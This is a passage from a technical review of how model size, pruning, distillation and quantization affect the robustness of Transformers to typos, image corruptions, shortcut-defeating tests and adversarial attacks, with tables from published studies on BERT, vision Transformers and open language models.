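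The law concerns training data, and its connection to errors on new, perturbed inputs is still unclear. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by showing that a smooth model that has memorized label noise does worse on perturbed test data than on perturbed training data. Its bound does not involve the number of parameters, so it can't show how compression affects that gap.

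### Spare features average out noise

A simpler argument applies directly to random noise. Suppose a model labels reviews as positive (+1) or negative (−1) by averaging four internal features and taking the sign of the result. On clean input, each feature equals the correct label. Noise adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 to each feature, so the model makes a mistake only if the average of the four errors exceeds 1 in the wrong direction.

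Averaging four features with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error from 0.8 to 0.4. The margin is then 2.5 standard deviations, and the model is wrong on 0.6% of noisy inputs. If compression leaves only one feature, the margin is 1.25 standard deviations and the error rate is 10.6%. Both versions are always right on clean input, so noise lowers the compressed model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points more than the original's.

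| Features kept | Errors on clean input | Errors, independent noise | Errors, noise with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The last column shows how much the benefit of spare features depends on their noise being independent. When the features share part of their noise, averaging removes less of it, so compression takes away less protection. If the noise were identical in all four features, the error rate would be 10.6% however many the model kept. Spare features should help most against pixel grain, which varies from one pixel to the next, and less against blur or a misspelled keyword that distorts every feature in the same way.

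*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) bears on whether compressed Transformers have fewer spare components. It compares GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, with DistilGPT2, its distilled version with six layers and 82 million parameters. The models had to continue number sequences hidden in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams disabled attention heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with an average computed on corrupted sequences, then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct next number over the last number in the sequence.

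| Role of the disabled head | Loss of preference, GPT-2 | Loss of preference, DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% |

The pattern also appeared in BERT and DistilBERT and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-billion-parameter student. Across the three pairs, disabling a component hurt the student on average 2.6 to 4 times as much as the teacher. Some of this difference is expected, because DistilGPT2 and DistilBERT have half as many layers as their teachers and so depend more on each component. But that alone would only roughly double the average harm.

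Haskins and Adams take these results as a sign that students are less robust, but they disabled parts of the model and left the input undisturbed. A typing error reaches all the heads, including any backups, so a model that still works after losing a head may still fail on a misspelled word. The study supports the redundancy argument's premise that distilled models have fewer backups, but it doesn't test the conclusion that they handle noisy input worse. Compressed models may also be fragile for a different reason, such as compressed BERT's reliance on superficial shortcuts in its training data.

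### Compression tuned on clean data

Many pruning methods use a small sample of ordinary text or images, called calibration data, to decide which weights to remove. They try to keep each layer's output on this sample close to the original. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, give a formula for the resulting damage, the average squared change in the layer's output:

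Damage = Σ λᵢ ‖ΔW vᵢ‖²

Here Δ*W* is the change in the weight matrix from pruning, the *vᵢ* are perpendicular directions in the layer's input space, and λᵢ is the average squared size of the inputs along *vᵢ*. If the calibration inputs are close to zero along a direction, even a large weight error in that direction adds very little to the layer's output error on those inputs.

Noise can use those directions. If it adds an independent random error with variance τ² to every input of the layer, each λᵢ becomes λᵢ + τ², and errors that were nearly free on clean data start to matter. Take a layer with one busy direction (λ = 1) and one quiet one (λ = 0.01), and noise with τ² = 0.25. Compression A puts almost all its error in the quiet direction, while B divides its error equally:

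| | Squared weight error, busy direction | Squared weight error, quiet direction | Damage, clean input | Damage, noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On clean data, A does less than a quarter of B's damage. On noisy data, it does twice as much.

Pruning methods differ in how closely they fit the clean data. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and ignores the inputs. Wanda also uses the average squared size of each weight's input, and SparseGPT approximately minimizes the full formula. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of several language models, using 128 text samples for calibration, and tested how well existing tools for interpreting the models' internal signals still worked. Magnitude pruning did the most harm, as the formula predicts, but their text had no added noise. In this example, the extra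 damage from noise is τ² times the total squared weight error, the quantity that magnitude pruning minimizes. Its disadvantage should therefore shrink as noise increases, though it may not disappear.

Damage here means distance from the original model, which can itself be wrong. If the original layer amplified noise along the quiet direction, a pruned layer that discards input along that direction will differ from the original and may well be more accurate.

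### How compression can make a model less sensitive

In another version of the review classifier, one feature is useful and three carry no information. The useless features are zero on clean input. On noisy input, all four features pick up independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The model's score is the useful feature plus half of each useless one. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 1.06, and 17.2% of answers on noisy input are wrong. Removing the three useless features lowers the error rate to 10.6%. Accuracy on clean input is again perfect before and after.

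Haskins and Adams found a mild case of this kind in GPT-2. One of its feed-forward blocks pushed the model toward repeating the last number instead of continuing the sequence. Disabling the block increased the preference for the correct number by 0.146, compared with a total preference of about 6.1. DistilGPT2 had no clear counterpart to this block. Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation can act as a regularizer, which discourages a model from learning accidental details of its training data. But the gain from disabling the block was small, and they again measured it on undisturbed input.

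A smaller model may also be unable to memorize noisy labels. Peter notes in his review of earlier results that fitting the training data below the noise level requires a number of parameters that grows in proportion to *n*ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Strong compression can therefore push the training error back above the noise level, where the universal law no longer applies. The compressed model may then be smoother than the original, or it may have lost useful knowledge along with the memorized noise.

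Rounding during training can have a similar regularizing effect. If a layer's output passes through further weights *a*, and the rounding errors in the layer's weights are treated as random with variance *s*², these errors add *s*²‖*a*‖²‖*x*‖² to the variance of the final output for an input *x*. Training therefore favors smaller weights *a*, which also amplify input noise less.

Rounding the intermediate results can also remove a disturbance completely. With 16 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, a signal of 0.07 that noise raises to 0.12 still rounds to 0.067. But a signal of 0.13 that rises to 0.14 jumps from 0.067 to 0.2, so rounding turns a disturbance of 0.01 into one of 0.13. Theory alone can't predict which effect is larger in a whole Transformer, so the gaps have to be measured after 4-bit quantization.

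The effect of pruning on robustness is just as hard to predict from clean scores. In both versions of the review classifier, removing three features leaves clean accuracy at 100%, but it lowers accuracy on noisy input when the features are duplicates and raises it when they are useless. A pruning method can't distinguish these cases using clean accuracy alone, but adding noisy examples to the calibration data would make that possible.

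## Are Transformers built small more fragile than large ones?

Small vision Transformers usually lose more accuracy on corrupted images than large ones of the same design. For language models given text with typing errors, whether small models are more fragile depends on the formula used to measure fragility, and two models of equal size can differ more than a small and a large one. None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of size from the effect of differences in training.

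### Typing errors in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open language models on text with simulated typing errors. The models belong to three families (Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3), each with three sizes between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Each size comes in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

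The errors come from MulTypo, a program that imitates a person typing on a physical keyboard. At a typo rate of 10%, it puts five errors into a 50-word text. The chance of choosing a word grows with the square root of its length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely to get an error as a four-letter one. The program never selects a word's first letter and is more likely to select later ones. It then drops a letter, replaces it with its neighbor on the keyboard, or swaps two adjacent letters that a typist would hit with different hands, each 28.25% of the time. The other 15.25% of the time, it adds a letter. It leaves numbers unchanged because an error in one could change the correct answer.

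Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether MulTypo's errors looked natural. English raters accepted 10 of 15 sentences on average, compared with 4.8 of 15 when the errors ignored the keyboard layout. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo's errors were rated no more natural. Realism also affects model scores. On math word problems with a 10% typo rate, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 53.8% with MulTypo's errors and 46.9% with errors that ignored the layout.

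The main results cover five tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, exam questions, math word problems and translation. Zhao and colleagues report each instruction-tuned model's average score at a 10% typo rate and its relative drop. Dividing the noisy score by one minus the relative drop recovers the clean score:

| Model | Parameters | Clean score | Noisy score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
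|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 23.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 61.4 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 31.7 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 38.5 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 29.5 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 48.5 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% |
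| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.9 | 5.7% |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, the smallest Gemma and OLMo models each lose only about 0.1 points more than the largest model in their family. Their relative drops are larger because they start from clean scores less than half as high. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the relative drops that larger models are more robust. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models have the same relative drop, but the smallest loses about 1.2 fewer points, and the middle one does worst on both measures.

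That doesn't make the small models equally robust, because some of them started with scores close to what guessing would earn. Three of the five tasks offer a fixed set of answers, so guessing would earn about 17 points if all five count equally. The smallest OLMo starts at 18.0. Counting only points above the guessing level, the smallest Gemma loses 33% of its score and the largest loses 5%. The guessing level is only a rough guide, since the models write their answers freely and can score below it by giving no valid answer.

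The relative drop in score varies more between languages than between model sizes. Averaged over tasks, it ranges from −2.0% in English to 11.9% in Russian for Gemma, from 3.0% in English to 15.8% in Russian for OLMo, and from 3.3% in French to 17.5% in Bengali for Qwen. Gemma's drop in English is negative because its score rose from 56.4 to 57.5 when the text contained typos. This is probably chance, so a difference of one point means little in these results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better in languages with plentiful training data and a Latin script.

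A harder test gives some evidence that larger models are more robust. On competition math problems in five languages, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was generally more robust than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. But there were only 60 problems per language, so each score has a standard error of up to 6 points.

### Models of equal size

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. The models had to sort a user's request into one of a fixed set of categories, as a voice assistant does before setting an alarm or playing a song. For the noise test, they randomly substituted, inserted and deleted letters in 500 short commands, with 60 possible categories.

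| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Reported drop with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 62.4% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 64.2% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 71.8% | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 51.8% | 25.9 |

Ganesh and colleagues describe the accuracy drops as percentage points, but they are probably relative. With 500 commands, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 points, and none of the four figures is a multiple of 0.2. As relative drops, all four correspond to a whole number of commands. For example, Qwen2 classified 359 clean commands correctly, and a net loss of 42 is a drop of 11.7%.

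On either reading, typos did at least nine times as much damage to Qwen2 as to Qwen2.5, the next generation from the same developer at the same size. Qwen2 had the highest clean accuracy of all 41 models, 9.4 points above Qwen2.5, but with typos the two scored within two points of each other. The gap in damage is at least 38 commands, probably too many for chance alone, although Ganesh and colleagues sampled the typos only once. Parameter count can't explain the gap. The two generations were trained differently, but the test doesn't show which difference matters.

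The DeepSeek model's large drop may instead come from the 20-token output limit that Ganesh and colleagues set, because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same kind used all 20 tokens on reasoning and scored zero even on clean commands. If typos make the larger model reason for longer, it will reach the limit more often.

Other kinds of noise lowered accuracy much less than typos did. Swapping adjacent words lowered it by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation had almost no effect. Converting the commands to lowercase changed no model's accuracy, which suggests that the commands were already lowercase.

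The study provides little evidence about the very smallest models. Ganesh and colleagues concentrate on the 28 models with a clean accuracy above 30%, because drops in accuracy are mostly random when a model barely works. Only two of the nine models below 1.5 billion parameters pass that threshold, so many of the smallest models fail at this task even without noise.

### Larger vision Transformers need more data to gain robustness

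Vision research offers better evidence on size because ImageNet-C gives every model the same corrupted images. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared vision Transformers with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters in an early study, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. Each model had been pretrained on one of three image collections of very different sizes, then trained on the standard ImageNet set. The table gives their accuracy averaged over all corruptions and severities, and the share of clean accuracy that remains.

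| Pretraining images | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 86 million | 77.9% | 52.2% | 67% |
| 1.3 million | 307 million | 76.5% | 49.3% | 64% |
| 12.8 million | 86 million | 84.0% | 65.8% | 78% |
| 12.8 million | 307 million | 85.1% | 70.0% | 82% |
| 12.8 million | 632 million | 85.1% | 71.1% | 84% |
| 300 million | 86 million | 84.1% | 67.7% | 80% |
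| 300 million | 307 million | 87.1% | 76.1% | 87% |
| 300 million | 632 million | 88.3% | 78.7% | 89% |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the larger model performs worse on both clean and corrupted images. With 300 million, each increase in size improves performance, and more so on corrupted images than on clean ones. The 86-million-parameter model loses 16.4 points to corruption, while the 307-million-parameter model loses 11.1.

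Clean accuracy differs in that comparison, but it is nearly equal in another pair of models, at 81.3% for the one with 86 million parameters and 81.0% for the one with 307 million. Both split the image into patches 32 pixels wide instead of 16 and were pretrained on 12.8 million images. On corrupted images, the smaller model scores 62.8% and the larger one 65.1%. The larger model is therefore less fragile by every measure, although this result rests on one training run per size.

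Pretraining on more data can also improve robustness more than adding parameters does. The 86-million-parameter model pretrained on 12.8 million images beats the 307-million-parameter model pretrained on 1.3 million by 16.5 points on corrupted images.

### Most of the loss comes at the smallest sizes

Most phones and cameras need models smaller than 86 million parameters. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*, measured dozens of published vision Transformers on ImageNet-C, some with fewer than 5 million parameters. Two of the series, T2T-ViT and DeiT, cover this range well:

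| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Absolute drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T-ViT-7 | 4.3 million | 71.7% | 39.5% | 32.3 | 55% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 21.5 million | 81.5% | 57.9% | 23.6 | 71% |
| T2T-ViT-19 | 39.2 million | 81.9% | 59.4% | 22.5 | 73% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 64.0 million | 82.3% | 61.4% | 20.9 | 75% |
| DeiT-T | 5.7 million | 72.1% | 44.2% | 27.9 | 61% |
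| DeiT-S | 22.0 million | 79.8% | 57.2% | 22.6 | 72% |
| DeiT-B | 86.6 million | 81.8% | 62.1% | 19.7 | 76% |

Going from the largest T2T-ViT to the smallest adds 11.4 points of excess loss, 8.7 of them in the last step, from 21.5 to 4.3 million parameters. That step is also the biggest reduction, at fivefold, while the two earlier steps together shrink the model only threefold. Per halving of the parameter count, the excess loss averages about 3.7 points in the last step and 1.7 before it. The DeiT steps are easier to compare because both are close to fourfold. Going from DeiT-B to DeiT-S adds 2.9 points of excess loss, and going from DeiT-S to DeiT-T adds 5.3.

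Results are similar on a second set of corruptions, which accounts for the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Accuracy on this set falls by 16.3 points from the largest T2T-ViT to the smallest, and 13.8 of those points are lost between the two smallest models.

The pattern extends beyond two designs. In all 15 model series that Tian and colleagues list in at least two sizes, the smallest model retains the smallest share of its clean accuracy. Differences in clean accuracy could explain part of this, since the smallest T2T-ViT is also 9.8 points less accurate than the next size up on clean images.

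Seven of the models, however, have nearly the same clean accuracy, between 81.5% and 81.9%. Among six of these, the larger models are more robust. The four with 17 to 28 million parameters score between 55.3% and 57.9% on corrupted images, T2T-ViT-19, with 39 million, scores 59.4%, and DeiT-B, with 87 million, scores 62.1%. The seventh, PVTv1-L, has 61 million parameters but the lowest score, 53.3%, so a poor design can cancel the benefit of size.

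DeiT models were trained on only the 1.3 million ImageNet images, yet the larger ones were more robust, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw no such gain with the same number of images. The most likely explanation is that larger models need more images. DeiT's training recipe augments the data by mixing, cropping and recoloring images, and its gains are all below 87 million parameters. Above that size, the gains may stop. In the XCiT series, going from 84 to 189 million parameters slightly lowers accuracy on corrupted images, from 61.3% to 60.9%. A shortage of data is therefore a weaker objection to enlarging a 5-million-parameter model than to enlarging one of 86 million.

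### Attacks follow a different pattern

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also attacked their models, with full knowledge of the weights and changes of at most one gray level per pixel. An eight-step gradient attack on 1,000 images left these accuracies:

| Pretraining images | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| 12.8 million | 10.3% | 16.2% |
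| 300 million | 5.4% | 19.7% |

When trained on the smallest dataset, the two sizes are about equally vulnerable to attacks, and with more data the larger model is clearly better. The same pattern holds for corruptions. For the smaller model, however, more data raises accuracy on corrupted images from 52.2% to 67.7% but reduces accuracy under attack by more than half. Someone who tested only attacks would therefore advise against the larger dataset for this model, even for uses where corruptions matter more, such as a camera operating in the rain.

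The universal law of robustness may help explain the contrast, since its lower limit on worst-case sensitivity rises with the number of training examples per parameter. But the law applies only to models that have memorized noisy labels, and the experiment doesn't show whether these models had. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found exceptions. For the 307-million-parameter model with larger patches, accuracy under attack rose from 16.0% to 24.7% with the middle collection and fell to 17.6% with the largest.

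### Designs made for mobile devices

MobileViT, a small design for phones, combines convolutions with Transformer layers. In *Beyond ImageNet*, Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025) compared it with ten other mobile designs, nearly all with about 2.5 million parameters. They trained every model from scratch on each of seven image collections, which include everyday objects, dog breeds, skin lesions and indoor scenes.

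To measure "cross-dataset robustness", they rescale each model's accuracy on each dataset from 0 (the worst of the 11 models) to 1 (the best), then average the results and subtract half their variance. MobileViT came third with 0.796, behind two convolutional designs, EfficientNet (0.962) and ConvMixer (0.853). The subtraction lowers MobileViT's score by only about 0.01, so the measure mostly reflects average accuracy.

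This study provides little evidence about noise, because its test images contain no added corruption and each model is trained and tested on the same collection, with no deliberate distribution shift. It also cannot show an effect of size, since the models are all about equally large. It does show that design matters a lot at that size, with accuracy on dog breeds ranging from 29.6% to 63.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that the Transformer parts of MobileViT brought little additional benefit, but that result leaves open whether they help with blur or sensor noise.

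In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained MobileNetV2, an older mobile design without Transformer layers, on 100 ImageNet categories and froze its first layers early in training. Freezing lowered the model's mean corruption error from 95.8 to 92.8 without changing the number of parameters, though clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. They argue that the first layers respond most consistently to corrupted images early in training and lose some of this stability later.

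### Data, training and tokens compared with size

Training on noise can make up for a fourfold difference in size. Tian and colleagues trained DeiT-S further on a mixture of clean images and images with added noise, while a small second network learned to produce the noise that harmed the model most. Together with two small changes to the design, this raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 57.2% to 64.7%, above the 62.1% of the ordinary DeiT-B, which has four times as many parameters. Accuracy also rose by 5.7 points on corruptions other than noise, so the gain extends beyond the kind of disturbance used in training. Similar training also helps large models, raising DeiT-B to 68.4%, so a small model catches up only with a large one that has not been trained this way.

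The choice of tokens also matters. Using smaller patches increases the number of tokens an image model processes but barely changes its number of parameters. Patches can overlap, so each token includes a few pixels from its neighbors. Tian and colleagues tried this on Swin-T, a vision Transformer with 28 million parameters that computes attention within small windows of the image. The table compares such changes with increases in model size. The last column gives the reduction in excess loss, which is the gain on corrupted images minus the gain on clean ones.

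| Change | Gain, clean images | Gain, corrupted images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the parameters (DeiT-S to DeiT-B) | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 3.6 times the parameters (86 to 307 million, 300 million images) | 3.0 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Ten times the pretraining images (86 million parameters) | 6.1 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| Training on noise (DeiT-S, original design) | 0.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Overlapping patches (Swin-T) | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
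| Patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32 (86 million parameters, 300 million images) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

The rows come from different models and two versions of the corruption test, so small differences between them mean little. Size clearly has an effect of its own, but training on noise and using more data reduce excess loss at least as much, and overlapping patches reduce it nearly as much. Some of the gain from training on noise comes from the additional training itself, since training DeiT-S further without noise raised its corrupted accuracy by 1.9 points. Training recipes also matter for convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues raised the corrupted accuracy of ResNet-50, without changing its size, from 39.2% to 43.1% by resetting its first layers to an earlier state during training, and to 46.5% by combining this with an improved recipe.

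There is much less evidence about tokens for language models. A tokenizer trained on little Bengali or Russian text may split even correctly spelled words in those languages into many pieces, as it does with misspelled ones. This could contribute to the large drops that Zhao and colleagues measured in Bengali and Russian, but so could a shortage of training text for the model. Separating these two causes would require models that differ only in their tokenizer, and neither language study includes such a pair.

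## Do pruning and distillation make language and speech models more fragile?

Comparing a pruned or distilled model with its original tests the effect of size more directly than comparing separately trained models, because the small model is derived from the large one. The results so far depend on how the input is disturbed. Compressed language models usually lose more performance than their originals under deliberate attack and on tests designed to defeat shortcuts. Compression caused little or no extra loss in two tests closer to everyday noise, one that gave a pruned code model altered function names and one that gave a distilled speech recognizer audio with pub noise.

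### BERT on tests that defeat shortcuts

Du and colleagues, who introduced the relative bias ratio, did most of their work in 2021, and the final version appeared in 2023. Their subject is BERT-base, so the results are history rather than a guide to current models. But they shrank the same model in several ways and trained all the versions with the same settings. For each of three tasks, they paired a standard development set, which gives the clean score, with test sets in which superficial cues mislead:

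- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. Its counterpart, HANS, has 30,000 artificial pairs with many shared words. For example, "The judge near the lawyer slept" contains every word of "The lawyer slept" but doesn't imply it.
- FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim. In its two counterparts, with 712 examples each, the wording of the claim no longer gives the answer away.
- QQP asks whether two questions mean the same. Its counterparts, called PAWS, have 8,000 pairs from Wikipedia and 677 from QQP itself.

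For the main pruning test, Du and colleagues removed the smallest individual weights while training BERT on each task. They compared the pruned models with two distilled models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and with two six-layer models made without distillation. One is BERT's first six layers, and the other is a small BERT pretrained from scratch. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The shifted FEVER score is the mean of its two test sets.

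| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, shifted | QQP | PAWS, Wikipedia | Average bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 61.7 | 90.9 | 48.9 | 1 |
| 20% pruned | 87.2 | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 60.8 | 90.7 | 47.2 | 1.088 |
| 40% pruned | 65.4 | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 60.6 | 90.5 | 46.6 | 1.101 |
| 60% pruned | 43.6 | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 45.9 | 1.132 |
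| 70% pruned | 32.7 | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 1.127 |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 66 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 57.1 | 89.9 | 46.8 | 1.162 |
| First six layers | 66 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 56.5 | 90.0 | 46.0 | 1.155 |
| Six layers, pretrained | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 58.7 | 90.0 | 46.4 | 1.130 |

The result for 60% pruning shows how the last column is calculated. On MNLI, the pruned model falls from 83.4% to 52.8%, a relative drop of 36.69%, and BERT falls from 84.2% to 59.8%, a relative drop of 28.98%. Dividing the pruned model's drop by BERT's gives 1.266, and averaging this with the ratios for FEVER (1.068) and QQP (1.061) gives 1.132.

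At 20% pruning, clean scores are intact on all three tasks, but accuracy on HANS has already fallen by 4.3 points. At 60%, the excess loss is 6.2 points on HANS, but only 1.7 on FEVER and 2.3 on the Wikipedia pairs. These losses would not be noticeable from clean scores alone until about 70% pruning.

HANS exaggerates the pattern, however, because it has only two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. BERT scores only 9.8 points above that, and DistilBERT and MiniLM score 1.2 and 1.4 points above it, so compression removed nearly all of BERT's small advantage over guessing. On the Wikipedia pairs, which also have two possible answers, even the original BERT scores slightly below 50%.

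All these sentences are also correctly spelled. The tests measure one kind of distribution shift, in which a shortcut learned from the training data stops working. A model that relies on shared words might also fail when a typo makes two matching words look different, but Du and colleagues did not test that.

They also removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, or about 5% of its parameters. Three versions pruned this way scored 84.0% to 84.2% on MNLI, the same as the original, but 53.7% to 55.5% on HANS. Removing 5% of the parameters as whole heads therefore lowered the HANS score about as much as removing 20% to 40% as individual weights. This comparison is rough because the three versions' HANS scores differ by up to 1.8 points.

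### Five models of about 66 million parameters

BERT with 40% of its weights pruned has about as many parameters as each of the four six-layer models. Its average bias ratio is 1.10, compared with 1.13 for the model pretrained at that size, 1.155 for BERT's first six layers, and 1.16 for the two distilled models. Du and colleagues conclude that distillation itself contributes to the fragility, because the distilled models have higher ratios than undistilled models of the same size.

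The evidence for that conclusion is weak. DistilBERT's ratio is only 0.004 higher than the truncated model's, and on QQP both distilled models have lower ratios than both undistilled ones. Most of the difference comes from MNLI, where all four models score within about two points of guessing on HANS. When HANS scores are that close to guessing, a higher clean score raises the ratio. MiniLM's ratio on MNLI is 1.309 and the truncated model's is 1.247. If MiniLM had the truncated model's lower clean score of 80.8% but kept its own HANS score, its ratio would be 1.256, so most of its apparent extra fragility comes from better accuracy on ordinary sentences.

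The pruned model's advantage is more convincing. It scores 54.7% on HANS, while the six-layer models score between 51.2% and 52.2%, and it leads them by two to four points on the shifted FEVER sets. The pruned model keeps all twelve layers, so its advantage fits Haskins and Adams's finding that six-layer students depend more heavily on each component than their teachers do. But its zeroed weights save no space in an ordinary file, while the six-layer models are smaller.

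### Easy examples, hard examples and a remedy

Du and colleagues used an existing division of the MNLI development set into easy and hard examples to find out where the pruned models fail. The easy examples contain cues that give the answer away without any comparison of the two sentences. At 40% pruning, the model got 91.0% of the easy examples and 74.9% of the hard ones right, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85%, the gap was 22.7 points, though the researchers otherwise stopped at 70% because training becomes unstable beyond that. The compressed models also tended to be overconfident on easy examples. Du and colleagues infer that a model with less capacity keeps the shortcuts but loses the knowledge that harder cases need.

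Their remedy, Robust Model Compression, makes the student less certain about easy examples. To identify these in data not already divided into easy and hard, they prune BERT to five levels between 20% and 85% and record each model's loss, a measure of its error, on every training example. An example counts as easy if its loss varies little across the five models, and as hard if its loss varies a lot because the heavily pruned models get it wrong. On the development set, which was already divided, this procedure agreed with the existing division for 82.8% of the examples.

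The variance *v* of each example is then rescaled to a difficulty *d* between α and 1:

*d* = α + (1 − α)(*v* − *v*_min) / (*v*_max − *v*_min)

The teacher, a BERT model already trained on the task, assigns a probability to each answer. The method raises each probability to the power *d* and rescales the results to add up to one before using them to train the student. For the hardest example, *d* is 1, so the probabilities don't change. For the easiest MNLI example, *d* is 0.5, so teacher probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1% become 76%, 16% and 8%. This is equivalent to using a distillation temperature of 2, so the method in effect gives each example its own temperature. The student's training objective gives a weight of 0.9 to matching these softened probabilities and 0.1 to matching the correct labels.

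Du and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and four alternatives:

| Training method | HANS, 40% pruned | Average bias ratio, 40% pruned | HANS, MiniLM | Average bias ratio, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7 | 1.101 | 51.4 | 1.162 |
| Distillation from BERT trained on the task | 56.2 | 1.063 | 53.7 | 1.103 |
| Distillation, equal smoothing for all examples | 56.5 | 1.036 | 53.8 | 1.085 |
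| Less weight on easy examples (focal loss) | 56.7 | 1.054 | 55.6 | 1.089 |
| More weight on examples BERT got wrong | 56.3 | 1.057 | 55.7 | 1.083 |
| Distillation, smoothing by difficulty | 58.6 | 0.990 | 57.8 | 1.041 |

Smoothing by difficulty did best for both models and did not lower their clean accuracy on MNLI. MiniLM gained 6.4 points on HANS, 2.3 of them from ordinary distillation from the task-trained BERT. Its accuracy on hard MNLI examples rose from 73.2% to 74.9%, while its accuracy on easy ones fell from 90.9% to 90.6%.

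The ratio of 0.990 compares a pruned BERT that received the special training with an original that didn't. The original might have gained as much from that training, so the ratio doesn't show that pruning makes BERT more robust. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires five pruned models before the training of the final one can start. It targets shortcuts, and whether it helps with typing errors is unknown.

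### Attacks on compressed BERT

Xu and colleagues, whose word-replacement attack reduced the original BERT's accuracy to 8.1%, ran the same attack on distilled and pruned versions. They also proposed measures of "loyalty", or how closely a compressed model imitates its original. Label loyalty is the percentage of examples to which both models give the same label, right or wrong. Probability loyalty compares the probabilities the two models assign to all the labels. It is one minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

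| Version of BERT | Clean accuracy | Label loyalty | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 12 layers | 84.5% | 100% | 8.1% |
| First six layers | 81.1% | 87.7% | 4.4% |
| DistilBERT | 82.4% | 88.9% | 5.9% |
| TinyBERT, six layers | 82.7% | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| BERT-of-Theseus, six layers | 81.8% | 88.1% | 8.3% |
| 45% of heads pruned | 80.9% | 87.8% | 9.1% |
| 45% of heads pruned, then further training | 83.2% | 89.1% | 7.2% |
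| 45% of heads pruned, then distillation | 84.2% | 93.3% | 8.3% |

DistilBERT's clean accuracy is only 2.1 points below BERT's, but the two models give different labels in 11% of cases. DistilBERT therefore makes many new mistakes, partly offset by examples that it gets right and BERT got wrong. Even if average accuracy barely changes, an engineer who tested the original model thoroughly on a particular group of users can't assume that the distilled model will behave the same way for them.

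The attack results are harder to interpret because every model's accuracy falls close to zero. DistilBERT scores 2.1 points below BERT on clean text and 2.2 points below it under attack, so the attack widens the gap by only 0.1 points. In relative terms, DistilBERT's accuracy under attack is 27% lower than BERT's. When accuracy is this low, the number of queries the attacker needs is a little more informative. It falls by about a tenth, from 89.6 per example for BERT to 80.8 for DistilBERT. Distillation seems to have made BERT slightly easier to attack, though BERT was already highly vulnerable.

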